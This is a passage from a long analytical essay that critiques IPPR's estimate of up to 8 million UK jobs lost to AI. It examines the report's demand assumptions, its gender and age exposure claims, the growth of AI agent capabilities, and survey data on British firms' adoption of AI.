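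Exposure is also an odd way to decide which occupations face fixed demand, since it doesn't measure how much more of the work people want. A hospital booking office with a long backlog could have very high exposure and still use every hour that AI saved, while copywriters could run out of customers at 30 per cent exposure.

The 4.4 million figure also conflicts with IPPR's estimate of how many jobs are highly exposed. The worst case and the central scenario differ by 3.5 million jobs, all of which must be in occupations below 40 per cent exposure, the only ones IPPR treats differently. Under the formula, these occupations can lose at most 17 per cent of their staff, so to lose 3.5 million jobs they would need to employ at least 21 million people, or nearly two-thirds of the workforce. But Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that two-thirds of jobs are *highly* exposed to integrated AI, which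 they define elsewhere as exposure above 40 per cent.

If only a third of jobs fall below the cut-off for "highly exposed", the central scenario should eliminate at least 6 million jobs, not 4.4 million. Reading "50 per cent faster" as half the time barely reduces the discrepancy. The GDP figures have the same problem, because nearly half of the maximum gain would have to come from the least exposed third of jobs. Perhaps IPPR used a different cut-off, or a rule for the central scenario that it did not publish. The 4.4 million estimate is harder to reproduce than the 7.9 million one, although it sounds more careful.

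Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that here-and-now AI could displace about a third of administrative jobs in the central scenario. This is also hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent productivity gain they give these occupations, because with fixed output that gain lets a firm do without only 21 per cent of its staff. The chart behind the claim shows jobs "exposed to" displacement, so the third may include everyone in the occupations above the line, even those who would keep their jobs.

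### What "unless government acts" rests on

"Up to 8 million" in the headline of IPPR's press release is accurate, since 7.9 million is the highest of the six results. "Jobs at risk" is less accurate, because in the model every occupation with some exposure loses jobs, and none loses more than about a third of its staff. Many more than 8 million people would therefore have reason to worry, but most of them would keep their jobs. The release describes the worst case as AI replacing "all jobs at risk", which wrongly suggests that AI could do 7.9 million particular jobs and none of the other 25 million.

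Nothing in the calculation corresponds to the words "unless government acts". IPPR writes in the release that the scenarios depend on policy choices, but the model includes no tax, subsidy, regulation or training scheme. The scenarios differ in demand. To get from 7.9 million lost jobs to none, customers would have to buy about 30 per cent more of what British workers produce. A government could perhaps ban dismissals, but a ban would not create demand for another £305 billion of output.

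Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue separately for government action, writing that the better outcomes "can only be realised through a wide range of targeted policy interventions". They argue that the British and US tax systems favour automation over human labour, and that unmanaged technological change has done lasting harm before. They also point to climate policy, where governments have successfully used incentives to steer which technologies firms adopt. These are reasonable grounds for wanting a policy, but they do not show that 7.9 million jobs would be lost without one, or how many jobs any policy would save.

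IPPR could have tested this using one of its own proposals, ringfencing, which means keeping a human involved in chosen tasks even where AI could do them. If ringfencing lowered average exposure from 59 to 49 per cent, the reconstructed loss would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 million jobs. A calculation like this would at least have estimated the effect of government action, though it would still have assumed that nobody finds new work.

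Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also treat one of their assumptions as a result. They write that their scenarios show that keeping more people in work can produce more output than automating as much as possible. But the full-displacement scenario has no GDP gain because they assumed that output would not grow.

Journalists presented the scenarios as firmer predictions than IPPR had made. In *AI 'apocalypse' could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K.*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried, Anghel (2024) wrote that IPPR's researchers estimated AI "will wipe out 8 million jobs" without any policy changes. That wording makes the extreme scenario the expected result of doing nothing. The word "unless" in IPPR's headline makes this reading unsurprising, but IPPR had written only that the worst case was "a real possibility".

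*AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years*, in the London business newspaper City AM, gave 59 per cent as the share of jobs at risk. IPPR's figure was a share of tasks, and 59 per cent of jobs would be over 19 million. The headline also gave the central scenario's GDP gain a five-year timeframe, though IPPR had set no date for it. The five years probably came from Jung's remark about how soon AI could transform knowledge work.

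The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the research "hugely speculative", Anghel reported. This is a fair description of the headline figure, but a weaker criticism of the full report, because Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had already written there that the scenarios were not predictions.

In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, a 2026 article for PoliticsHome, IPPR's own Powell describes the number more carefully than its press releases do, writing that the analysis "imagines scenarios" between eight million lost jobs and none. Powell adds that whether capable AI displaces workers also depends on legal certainty, on whether people prefer to deal with a human, and on what a machine costs compared with a worker. IPPR's calculation includes none of these factors. Powell still thinks the government should prepare now because clear evidence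 may arrive too late to act on, an argument that does not depend on the 7.9 million figure.

### Whether cheaper work creates more work

The main objection to the 7.9 million figure is that demand would not stay fixed. When AI makes something cheaper to produce, its price usually falls and people buy more of it. If they don't want more of it, they can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that a technology's effect on employment depends on how much demand rises, how much of the work the technology automates, and whether new kinds of work appear.

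The effect of assuming fixed demand is easy to see if demand goes into the reconstructed formula. Economists measure the response of demand by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that prices fall in line with the labour needed. With an elasticity of E, firms then need this share of their original staff:

(1 + 0.5e)^(E − 1)

When E is 0, customers buy no more at the lower price, and the loss is still 7.5 million jobs. At 0.5 it falls to about 4 million, so even a moderate response from customers would remove almost half of the worst-case loss. At 1, sales grow as fast as output per worker and no jobs are lost. Above 1, employment rises. This calculation is too simple to be a forecast, because wages are not a firm's only cost and firms may keep some of the savings as profit.

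*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a less comforting result from a more detailed model, a simulated labour market where AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment still rose 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5. It rose 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8, the last too small to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in every case. Firms put AI into new positions when they could grow and used it to replace people when they could not.

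The break-even point is higher in the simulation than in the simple formula, partly because the simulation has AI fill whole positions, while IPPR's model has it only speed up some of a person's tasks. A simulation cannot show how strongly British customers would respond to lower prices. But this one does support IPPR's view that the same amount of AI can lead to very different job losses, although it varied demand rather than government policy.

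Assuming fixed demand could also be too optimistic, because people who lose their jobs spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy where total spending depends on workers' incomes and firms automate more than is efficient. In the model, better AI increases this excess automation. Each firm has a reason to automate because it can then produce more and take sales from its rivals, but total spending does not grow with output, so when all firms automate, these gains cancel out. Lower prices let each pound buy more, so the model does not show that better AI makes people poorer overall.

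Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite earlier modelling of this risk, in which automation lowers consumption and GDP if too many people lose their incomes. In their own worst case, they leave the risk out and hold output constant while a quarter of workers lose their pay. Output can stay constant only if the people who gain the income spend it as readily as those who lost it.

They also accept that the main objection describes the past correctly. They attribute low unemployment after repeated waves of automation to rising incomes and new demand, and they mention the industries that computers created. But this does not reassure them, for the same reasons they give against the sceptics: speed, past dislocation and skills.

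The best of these arguments is probably the one about speed, that earlier waves took decades. In January to March 2023, ONS estimated that 81,000 people had been made redundant in the previous three months. At that rate it would take about 24 years for 7.9 million people to lose their jobs, and an economy that already copes with this many redundancies might absorb them. If it happened in five years, the rate would be nearly five times as high. IPPR gives no date for the 7.9 million, so it cannot say which of these its scenario resembles.

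Past dislocation, such as that of women in textiles, is good evidence that technology can push large groups out of paid work for a long time. It does not show how often that happens, and the computer industry is an example of a case where it did not.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan add that skills mismatches between workers and jobs are a particular problem in Britain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find a related weakness in most theoretical economic models, which compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has fully adjusted. These models leave out the period in between, when people are unemployed, have the wrong skills or face wages that are slow to change.

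All this is a serious reason to expect a painful transition, but it only weakly supports the full-displacement scenario, in which none of the 7.9 million ever finds a job. New work can still appear even if it comes too late for a particular secretary.

The full-displacement scenario leaves out new demand, although Jung and Srinivasa Desikan rely on it later in their report. They use the economist William Baumol's idea that as machines make some products cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on services that machines have not made cheaper. They therefore expect education, healthcare and entertainment to employ a larger share of workers, as happened when farming and manufacturing needed fewer people.

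### Where displaced workers could go

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan looked at where people might find other work, but only in the central scenario. They built a "job similarity metric" to match each occupation that loses staff with occupations that do not.

They began with the written task descriptions they had used to measure exposure. They set aside the tasks that AI could speed up, and compared the remaining tasks in the shrinking occupations with those in the other occupations. For this they used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The metric also accounts for seniority, so it does not match a junior clerk with a director's job.

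Leaving out the exposed tasks makes sense, because skill at typing minutes is not much help in finding a job once AI does most of the typing. It can also produce surprising matches. In the earlier example, the personal assistants' remaining tasks are greeting visitors, settling quarrels and finding missing equipment, which are fairly similar to the work of running a hotel reception.

The metric predicts many moves between back-office jobs. The largest flows include about 140,000 people moving from miscellaneous administrative jobs into management in transport and distribution, and about 120,000 from customer service into shop work. Some smaller occupations would receive far more people relative to their size, with newcomers equal to more than 75 per cent of the existing workforce in elementary administration jobs (the most basic office work) and about 50 per cent in some hospitality jobs.

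Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assume that these occupations need no more workers than before, so the newcomers would push down wages or everyone would have to share the same amount of work. If 75 people joined every 100 existing workers and total hours stayed the same, a five-day week would shrink to less than three days. With 50 newcomers per 100, it would shrink to a little over three.

Inflows of this size follow largely from the scenario's other assumptions. If two-thirds of jobs are in occupations that lose staff, the remaining third has about 11 million jobs. Moving 4.4 million people into those occupations would increase their workforce by 40 per cent on average, whichever occupations they were. The metric affects how unevenly people are spread across them. It cannot be used to test whether new jobs would appear, because Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed from the start that none would.

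Some of the matches are also hard to believe. The chart of occupations that would receive the largest inflows includes barristers and judges, pharmaceutical technicians, and guest house owners. A legal secretary may do some tasks that read like a barrister's, but cannot become one without years of training, and a guest house owner needs a property. Text similarity does not account for qualifications, capital, location or whether anyone is hiring. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not report checking their predictions against the moves British workers actually make between occupations, which would have been the obvious test.

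## Why office, entry-level and part-time jobs, and women, came out most exposed

In its press release, IPPR puts back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs at the highest risk, and describes women as "among the most affected" because more of them hold such jobs. These claims are about here-and-now AI, whereas the 8 million figure assumes integrated AI, so they don't show that most of the 8 million would be women or secretaries.

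Here-and-now AI also affects far fewer jobs. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan count 6 per cent of British jobs, or about 2 million, as "automatable" with it, presumably meaning jobs with more than 40 per cent exposure. Their evidence is much better for some groups than for others, because they measured exposure by occupation and had to infer it for the others.

### Office work

The table below shows the five occupations that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found most exposed to here-and-now AI. As a check, the last column gives each occupation's exposure level from *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a study for the Greater London Authority. Dwan-O'Reilly applied a 2025 index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, to British occupations. For the index, workers and experts rated how far AI could automate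 a set of tasks, and two language models extended their ratings to about 30,000 tasks. At Level 4, AI could automate most of an occupation's tasks. At Level 3, exposure is still high but some key tasks are much less exposed. Level 2 occupations have a mixture of more and less exposed tasks.

| Occupation | Tasks exposed to here-and-now AI | ILO level |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants and other secretaries | 69% | 3 |
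| Human resources administrators | 68% | 4 |
| Other researchers | 65% | 2 |
| Marketing associate professionals | 65% | 3 |
| Authors, writers and translators | 65% | 3 |

Only the first two are back-office jobs in the usual sense. The description fits broad groups of occupations better, where secretarial, customer service and administrative work have the highest exposure. The ILO index shows the same pattern. Of the 412 British occupations Dwan-O'Reilly classified, only 16 are at Level 4, and 13 of those are administrative or secretarial, including bookkeepers, data entry staff and typists.

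Dwan-O'Reilly explains that office administration consists largely of drafting documents and emails, scheduling, entering data and summarising. These tasks are routine and clearly defined, people do them on a computer, and few depend on location. Personal assistants probably come out one exposure level lower than bookkeepers because their work is more varied. The four in the earlier example also greeted visitors and settled quarrels.

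Text tasks probably contribute more than scheduling to exposure in the first wave. IPPR scored few organisational tasks, such as scheduling, as exposed to here-and-now AI, but most as exposed to integrated AI. A chatbot can write an email proposing a new time for a meeting, but it cannot move the meeting without access to the calendar. Personal assistants' score of 69 per cent is therefore surprisingly high. GPT-4's scores may reflect the use of plug-ins, which could already help with travel bookings in early 2024, but Jung and Srinivasa Desikan published too few individual task scores to check this.

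Henseke and colleagues also found that work with text is highly exposed. On average across their nine models, reading and writing long documents ranked among the four most exposed of 44 work activities, and physical strength and stamina ranked last in every model. But they placed senior managers, professionals and technicians at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, slightly above the 65th for a group that combines clerical workers with junior managers and associate professionals. One reason may be that they estimated how much time AI could save, while the ILO estimated how much of the work it could automate. The evidence that desk work is more exposed than manual work is therefore strong, but whether secretaries are more exposed than the people they work for depends on the measure.

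Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also looked for early signs in the United States. They mention IBM's decision in 2023 to pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI might do, which fits their ranking. They also mention that the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline workers with chatbots, which fits less well because IPPR's scoring treated highly social tasks as not exposed. Employers can still automate such tasks, sometimes badly, so the ranking may understate the risk in some caring jobs.

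### Entry-level jobs

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that "for a given job", entry-level positions are more at risk than experienced ones. They had no data on individual workers' experience, so they used O*NET's job zones, which sort occupations into five bands by the education, training and experience they require. They put the gap in risk between one band and the next at 14 percentage points in administrative jobs and 16 across all jobs.

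A job zone is a reasonable guide to how easily a newcomer could start in an occupation, but not to seniority within that occupation, because everyone in it has the same zone. A trainee solicitor is in a high zone, and a data entry clerk with 30 years' experience is in a low one. Job zones also combine education with experience, so some of the gap may be between jobs for school-leavers and jobs for graduates.

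The 16-point figure cannot apply across the whole economy. It appears in a passage about here-and-now AI, to which average exposure is 11 per cent, so a fall of 16 points per band would put exposure below zero one band above the average. The lowest bands also include cleaning and labouring, and IPPR found that none of the manual tasks in such jobs were exposed. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not describe the calculation, but they may have compared only closely related occupations, such as the several American ones that their crosswalk could match to a single British job title. That would explain the words "for a given job".

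Studies that use workers' ages disagree on whether younger workers are more exposed. In London, Dwan-O'Reilly found that 52 per cent of workers aged 16 to 29 were in exposed occupations, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 39 per cent of those over 50. Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, also found younger workers more exposed, using two different sets of scores. But in Henseke and colleagues' British data, people in their thirties, forties and fifties are about 7 to 8 percentile points more exposed than people in their twenties.

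The difference probably comes from where young people work. Many young Londoners start in finance, technology and professional services, while young people in a national sample are more likely to work in shops, bars and warehouses. Henseke and colleagues found that occupation accounts for at least 86 per cent of each significant gap between groups of workers, including the age gap.

None of this compares junior and senior colleagues in the same job. Dwan-O'Reilly thinks junior staff do more of the routine work that suits AI, but accepts that the ILO's scores cannot show it. The closest to direct evidence is Nurski and Ruer's review of productivity studies, which found that the less experienced or less skilled workers in an occupation consistently gained most from generative AI. By IPPR's definition, a larger speed-up means more exposure, so this supports its claim. Trainees could benefit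 by becoming useful sooner, or lose out if firms then needed fewer of them.

In its press release, IPPR wrote that young people are at high risk because firms will hire fewer of them. Some British employers have since reported cutting entry-level jobs, but nobody could have predicted that from the job-zone figures, which contain no information about hiring.

### Part-time jobs

The claim about part-time jobs has almost no support. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan make it only once, in the summary of *Transformed by AI*, with no figure, chart or footnote. They could have tested it, since the Labour Force Survey records people's hours.

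IPPR's method gives a part-time receptionist the same exposure as a full-time one, so its claim about part-time jobs can only mean that part-time workers are more often in exposed occupations. School secretaries and receptionists may fit that pattern, but many part-time jobs are in care and cleaning, which have very little exposure to here-and-now AI. Only a calculation could show which effect is larger.

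*When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 King's College London report by Seo and Chung, gives a different reason to worry about part-time workers. They write that when AI affects a job, employers are more likely to cut it if it is an "outsider" job, meaning part-time, fixed-term, low-paid or gig work. This argument is about job security, so it could be true even if part-time jobs are no more exposed to AI than others.

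### Women

In IPPR's estimate, women are more exposed than men only because more of them are secretaries and administrators, occupations it ranks as highly exposed. GPT-4 did not rate men's and women's work separately, so a male secretary has the same exposure as a female one.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan illustrate this with a chart that plots each occupation's exposure to here-and-now AI against the share of its workers who are women. In its title, they describe women as "disproportionately exposed". But neither the chart nor the text gives separate average exposures for women and men, so readers can't tell how large the difference is. They include no equivalent chart for integrated AI.

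IPPR's *The future is ours*, an earlier report on women and automation, also argued that automation may affect men and women differently because they tend to have different jobs. In that report, though, IPPR expected automation to reallocate work rather than eliminate it.

Later studies give figures by sex. The ILO's 2025 index has one for women, reported by UN News (2025), and one for men, given in an ILO press release carried by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade. The World Economic Forum (2025) published LinkedIn figures that divide American occupations into those AI is disrupting and those it is augmenting.

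| Source | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN News; eTrade for all | Jobs at highest risk of automation, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Dwan-O'Reilly | Level 4 jobs, London | 8% | 4% |
| World Economic Forum | Disrupted occupations, United States | 33.7% | 25.5% |
| World Economic Forum | Augmented occupations, United States | 20.5% | 24.1% |

Two other sources found almost no gap in exposure between men and women. In Henseke and colleagues' British survey, women are 0.04 percentile points above men on average, and the difference is at most two points in either direction in all nine models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that men and women have roughly the same exposure overall.

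These results are compatible. The OECD found that women are overrepresented in clerical jobs but underrepresented in the jobs its measure rates most exposed, such as chief executive and science or engineering professional. Women therefore come out as more exposed on a measure that ranks clerical work highest, but the gap shrinks or disappears if professional work scores as high.

The overall gap between men and women can be small. In Dwan-O'Reilly's figures for the whole UK, about 36 per cent of men are in exposed occupations, compared with 38 per cent of all workers, which implies about 40 per cent of women. A 2026 ILO brief put the British figure for women above 40 per cent. It also reported that 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16 per cent of male-dominated ones, but this counts occupations rather than people. IPPR was therefore probably right that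 women are more exposed to the kind of AI that can take over clerical work, but that doesn't make them much more exposed to AI in general.

### The textile parallel

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan open their summary with the loss of the textile work women did at home, an example of technology hitting women especially hard. The new factories needed fewer people, and social norms made factory jobs less accessible to women. They cite estimates that women's participation in paid work later fell from 25 per cent in 1851 to 10 per cent in 1901. They write that women's share of employment took 150 years to return to its late 18th-century peak, but they date the recovery to the 1980s, which would make it closer to 200 years.

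The case is a weak guide to what AI will do. Much of the damage came from moving work out of the home to places where women could not easily follow, whereas a secretary today already works in an office. The modern barrier that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan name is a mismatch between workers' skills and the jobs on offer, which is not specific to women. The steep fall after 1851 also came decades after the first machines, so other causes may have contributed.

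Seo and Chung suggest that women have less time to retrain or to learn to use AI because they do more unpaid care than men.

### What occupational exposure misses

*When AI Met Gender* describes four channels through which AI could affect women differently from men, one of which is the jobs women hold. Seo and Chung argue that most research on AI and gender looks only at this channel. It is also the only one IPPR measured. They add to IPPR's account of it because they think society's low regard for "supporting" work affects which jobs employers consider worth automating.

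Another channel is access to and use of AI. Seo and Chung report that women use generative AI less, partly because they rate their own competence lower and see more risk in it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) gives some support for this from 35 European countries. An occupation's exposure strongly predicts whether its workers use AI, but a gap in use between men and women persists.

The third channel is how organisations treat people who use AI. Seo and Chung describe a study in which British evaluators reviewed identical CVs written with AI's help. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and tended to see a man's use of AI as initiative. Managers also encourage men more than women to use AI. If this is common, telling women to use AI more will not be enough to close the gap.

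The last channel is that women hold a larger share of the "outsider" jobs that employers cut first. Seo and Chung expect the effects to be worst where several channels combine, as they might for a part-time administrator who has no time to retrain.

This framework is a useful correction to studies that look only at occupations, but it is built from a review of other people's research, and Seo and Chung do not estimate how much each channel matters. They also write that the ILO predicts female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be *replaced*. The ILO said that female-dominated occupations are almost twice as likely to be *exposed*, and it expects AI to change the quality of jobs more than their number.

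### Better-paid work and integrated AI

Exposure to here-and-now AI is concentrated among people on low and medium pay. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan plotted exposure against median hourly pay and found very few well-paid occupations with high exposure. With integrated AI, exposure rises more for higher earners, such as barristers, education professionals and financial managers. They also list brokers, IT managers, tax experts and graphic designers among the occupations that this second wave would transform.

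This makes sense for jobs that depend on information a chatbot does not have. A financial manager's forecast needs the company's accounts, so AI becomes much more useful once it can read them. By February 2025, IPPR's publicity emphasised white-collar work in general, under a headline about two in three white-collar tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues, and another American team led by Edward Felten, found that high earners were more exposed than low earners. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan attribute the disagreement to timing, since their own results move closer to the American ones when they assume integrated AI. But timing can only be part of the explanation, because even with integrated AI, their chart shows exposure "fairly evenly spread across wage levels".

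Differences in method probably explain some of the rest. IPPR told GPT-4 to answer no for integrated AI if a task involved authority or high stakes, which are more common in well-paid jobs. Felten's team matched what AI can do to the abilities each occupation uses. Advising a client on how to plead in court draws on reading and reasoning, which AI does well, so a measure based on abilities could give it a high score, but IPPR's rules would exclude it because the stakes are high. Dwan-O'Reilly notes that measures based on abilities may miss such constraints and often imply that more workers are exposed.

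Dwan-O'Reilly found high exposure among both lower and higher earners in London. The Level 4 jobs generally fall between the 10th and 30th percentiles of earnings, while many people between the 70th and 90th percentiles work in Level 2 and 3 professions. The ILO's method suggests that AI is more likely to automate the lower earners' work and to assist the higher earners with theirs.

### Which exposed workers could move

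High exposure does not necessarily lead to harm. The OECD found that between 2012 and 2022 employment grew faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that in highly exposed occupations women's employment grew faster than men's. That period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so the finding mostly shows that exposed occupations were doing well beforehand. A Greater London Authority evidence review (2026) found no sign that AI was replacing workers on a wide scale, although it was changing their tasks. AI can also leave people worse off even if they keep their jobs. The ILO warns that it can increase workloads and monitoring and reduce workers' control over what they do.

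How workers fare after losing a job depends a lot on how easily they can find another. Dwan-O'Reilly draws on research by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, into how well workers can adapt to losing a job to AI. Graduates in well-paid professions more often have skills that other employers want and enough resources to get through a change of career. Administrative workers in Level 4 jobs are generally paid less and may find it harder to move to other work. That difficulty is a better reason to worry about secretaries than their exposure score, since software developers can also be highly exposed but have far more options.

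Men in these jobs also face low pay and limited options, but women hold almost 60 per cent of London's Level 4 jobs, compared with 45 per cent of all jobs in the city. Even if jobs were lost at a similar rate at every level of exposure, women would therefore face more of the difficult moves to other jobs.

Dwan-O'Reilly expects younger workers to adapt more easily, because they change occupation more often, learn new tools faster and have spent less time in one specialism. But many professional careers begin in the administrative jobs most exposed to AI, and if those jobs disappear, young people lose a route into those careers. Research on earlier downturns has found that unemployment at the start of a career can reduce people's pay for years. Older workers in exposed jobs may find that their experience helps them judge AI's output, but they may get less training and be less confident with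 new software.

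## 2024 to 2026: AI that acts inside company systems, and its use in British firms

The worst case of 7.9 million lost jobs assumes that firms have connected AI to their own data and software, which few had done in March 2024. By late 2026 AI could do everything IPPR had assumed and much more, but most British firms either didn't use it or used it mainly to write text.

### IPPR's phases of adoption

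Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expected AI to spread through the economy in four phases, which they numbered from 0 to 3.

| Phase | How organisations use AI | Work affected | Tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals try it now and then | Small, scattered uses | No figure |
| 1 | Firms plug it into existing IT and change little else | Personal assistants, data entry staff, writers | 11% |
| 2 | AI gets access to a firm's data and can place orders or make bookings | Finance officers, brokers, IT managers, graphic designers | 59% |
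| 3 | Firms rebuild their processes around AI, and social norms or regulations change | Teachers, doctors, hospitality workers | No figure |

In March 2024 IPPR placed Britain in phase 0. It thought the country could move to phase 1, and perhaps soon to phase 2, "in the coming years". It also cited 2023 figures from Goldman Sachs showing that only one chief executive in twenty thought AI would matter much to their company within two years, but just under two-thirds thought it would have an effect within three to five.

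By 2026 roughly a third of British firms had reached something like phase 1, and a small minority may have reached phase 2. The technology was already good enough for phase 2, so firms' choices had become the main limit on further adoption.

### What AI agents can do

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's examples of integrated AI included GPT-4 searching the internet and a plug-in helping to book travel. An *AI agent* goes further, using software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. In February 2025, when IPPR publicised its next AI report, Jung said that agents made AI "not merely a tool" but "an actor". This directly contradicts Autor, who had compared AI to a calculator or a chainsaw.

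METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

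The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and on coding and optimisation tasks the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

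The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworks METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is probably longer than most of the tasks on IPPR's list take, so the length of office tasks is no longer much of an obstacle.

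Some office work is still hard to train AI to do because the results are hard to score. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training reinforces whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, as it can with code by running it. The minutes of an awkward meeting are much harder to score, because good minutes depend on what the people in the room need to remember and what they would rather not see in writing. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

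Models also did poorly on METR's own tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results do not establish a lasting limit, because few secretaries do either task, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

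A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most offices. An agent that pays half of the staff correctly is not much use to a payroll department unless somebody can find the mistakes quickly. Using a success rate of 80 per cent, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but a gap this large suggests that AI does much worse on messy real work than on tidy tests.

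Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the software results as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The criticism is fair, but the results are still relevant to offices. Much clerical work consists of moving information between emails, forms and spreadsheets, which an agent that can write and run its own code is well equipped to do.

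### IPPR's out-of-date limits

IPPR's 59 per cent figure is based on AI with GPT-4's ability. Models have improved much since then, and more tasks would now meet the threshold of being done at least 50 per cent faster with AI. Henseke and colleagues found that newer models do not consistently give higher ratings, so asking one to rate the tasks might not show this increase.

IPPR's assumed time saving is probably more out of date than its list of exposed tasks. IPPR assumed a 50 per cent speed-up on every exposed task, but with an agent the person may only have to give instructions and check the result. If that takes a fifth of the original time, firms would save 80 per cent of the time on 59 per cent of the work, or 47 per cent of all working time. With IPPR's other worst-case assumptions unchanged, that is about 15.6 million jobs, roughly double the published 7.9 million. This is only arithmetic,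 and it keeps the implausible assumption that customers buy no more when work becomes cheaper. But it means the published figure is not an upper limit for the AI of 2026.

IPPR also told GPT-4 to answer no for high-stakes tasks, though there were already signs in 2024 that AI could help with some of them. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited studies in which GPT-4 passed medical licensing exams and language models found the legal issues in contracts about as well as junior lawyers. But in another result they cited, a version of GPT-4 that could read images identified the body part in a medical scan only 69 per cent of the time. IPPR's estimate would be higher if it counted the help AI can give doctors and lawyers who still make the decisions.

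The exclusions for authority and empathy remain more convincing, because they partly reflect what people want from other people. The exclusion for tasks that would need re-engineering is less convincing than it was, because an agent that can use ordinary office programs needs fewer special connections.

All these changes raise the estimate of what AI could do. But the worst case also assumes that firms use AI wherever they can, and British firms are far from doing so.

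### How many British firms use AI

The longest-running figures come from the ONS business survey, in which the share of firms with at least ten staff that use AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone from January to April 2026 for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the government's main research on the subject. The survey's main result was that AI use doubled in a year from 16 to 32 per cent, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

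Other surveys give higher numbers. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) asked only businesses that handle digitised data. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey, mostly of small and medium-sized firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia.

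| Survey | Businesses covered | All using AI | Large firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, June 2026 | Ten or more staff | 35% | 49% |
| Government adoption survey, reported by Ingham | Sample of UK businesses | 32% | 52% |
| UK government data survey, 2025 to 2026 | Those handling digitised data | 41% | 82% |
| Chambers of Commerce, reported by IT Brief UK | 94% small or medium-sized | 54% | Not given |
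| Yotzov and colleagues, UK figure reported by ONS | Firms of senior executives surveyed | 71% | Not given |

Much of the difference between the surveys comes from who answered and what they counted as AI. In the data survey, 41 per cent of businesses that handled digitised data used AI. Those businesses made up 86 per cent of the total, so if the rest used no AI, about 35 per cent of all businesses used it, very close to the first two surveys. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited an official figure of 68 per cent for large firms in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Comparing that with ONS's 49 per cent for 2026 would imply that large firms had been giving up AI, so the two surveys must have measured different things. ONS's own series is a better guide to the trend because ONS asks a similar question each time.

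AI use is highest in the industries with the most desk work, consistent with IPPR's exposure scores. ONS found that 58 per cent of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 13 per cent in construction. Retail Week, using the same data, reported 15.7 per cent for wholesale and retail. In the government's adoption survey, real estate came second at 45 per cent. Dwelly, a lettings company that sells its own AI as part of its service, analysed that survey and put finance and business services at 39 per cent each.

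The ONS survey leaves out finance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. This seriously limits comparison with IPPR, which named brokers and finance officers in phase 2, and teachers and doctors in phase 3. Only 26.7 per cent of the businesses ONS approached replied, although that was still 38,637 responses.

### How deeply firms use it

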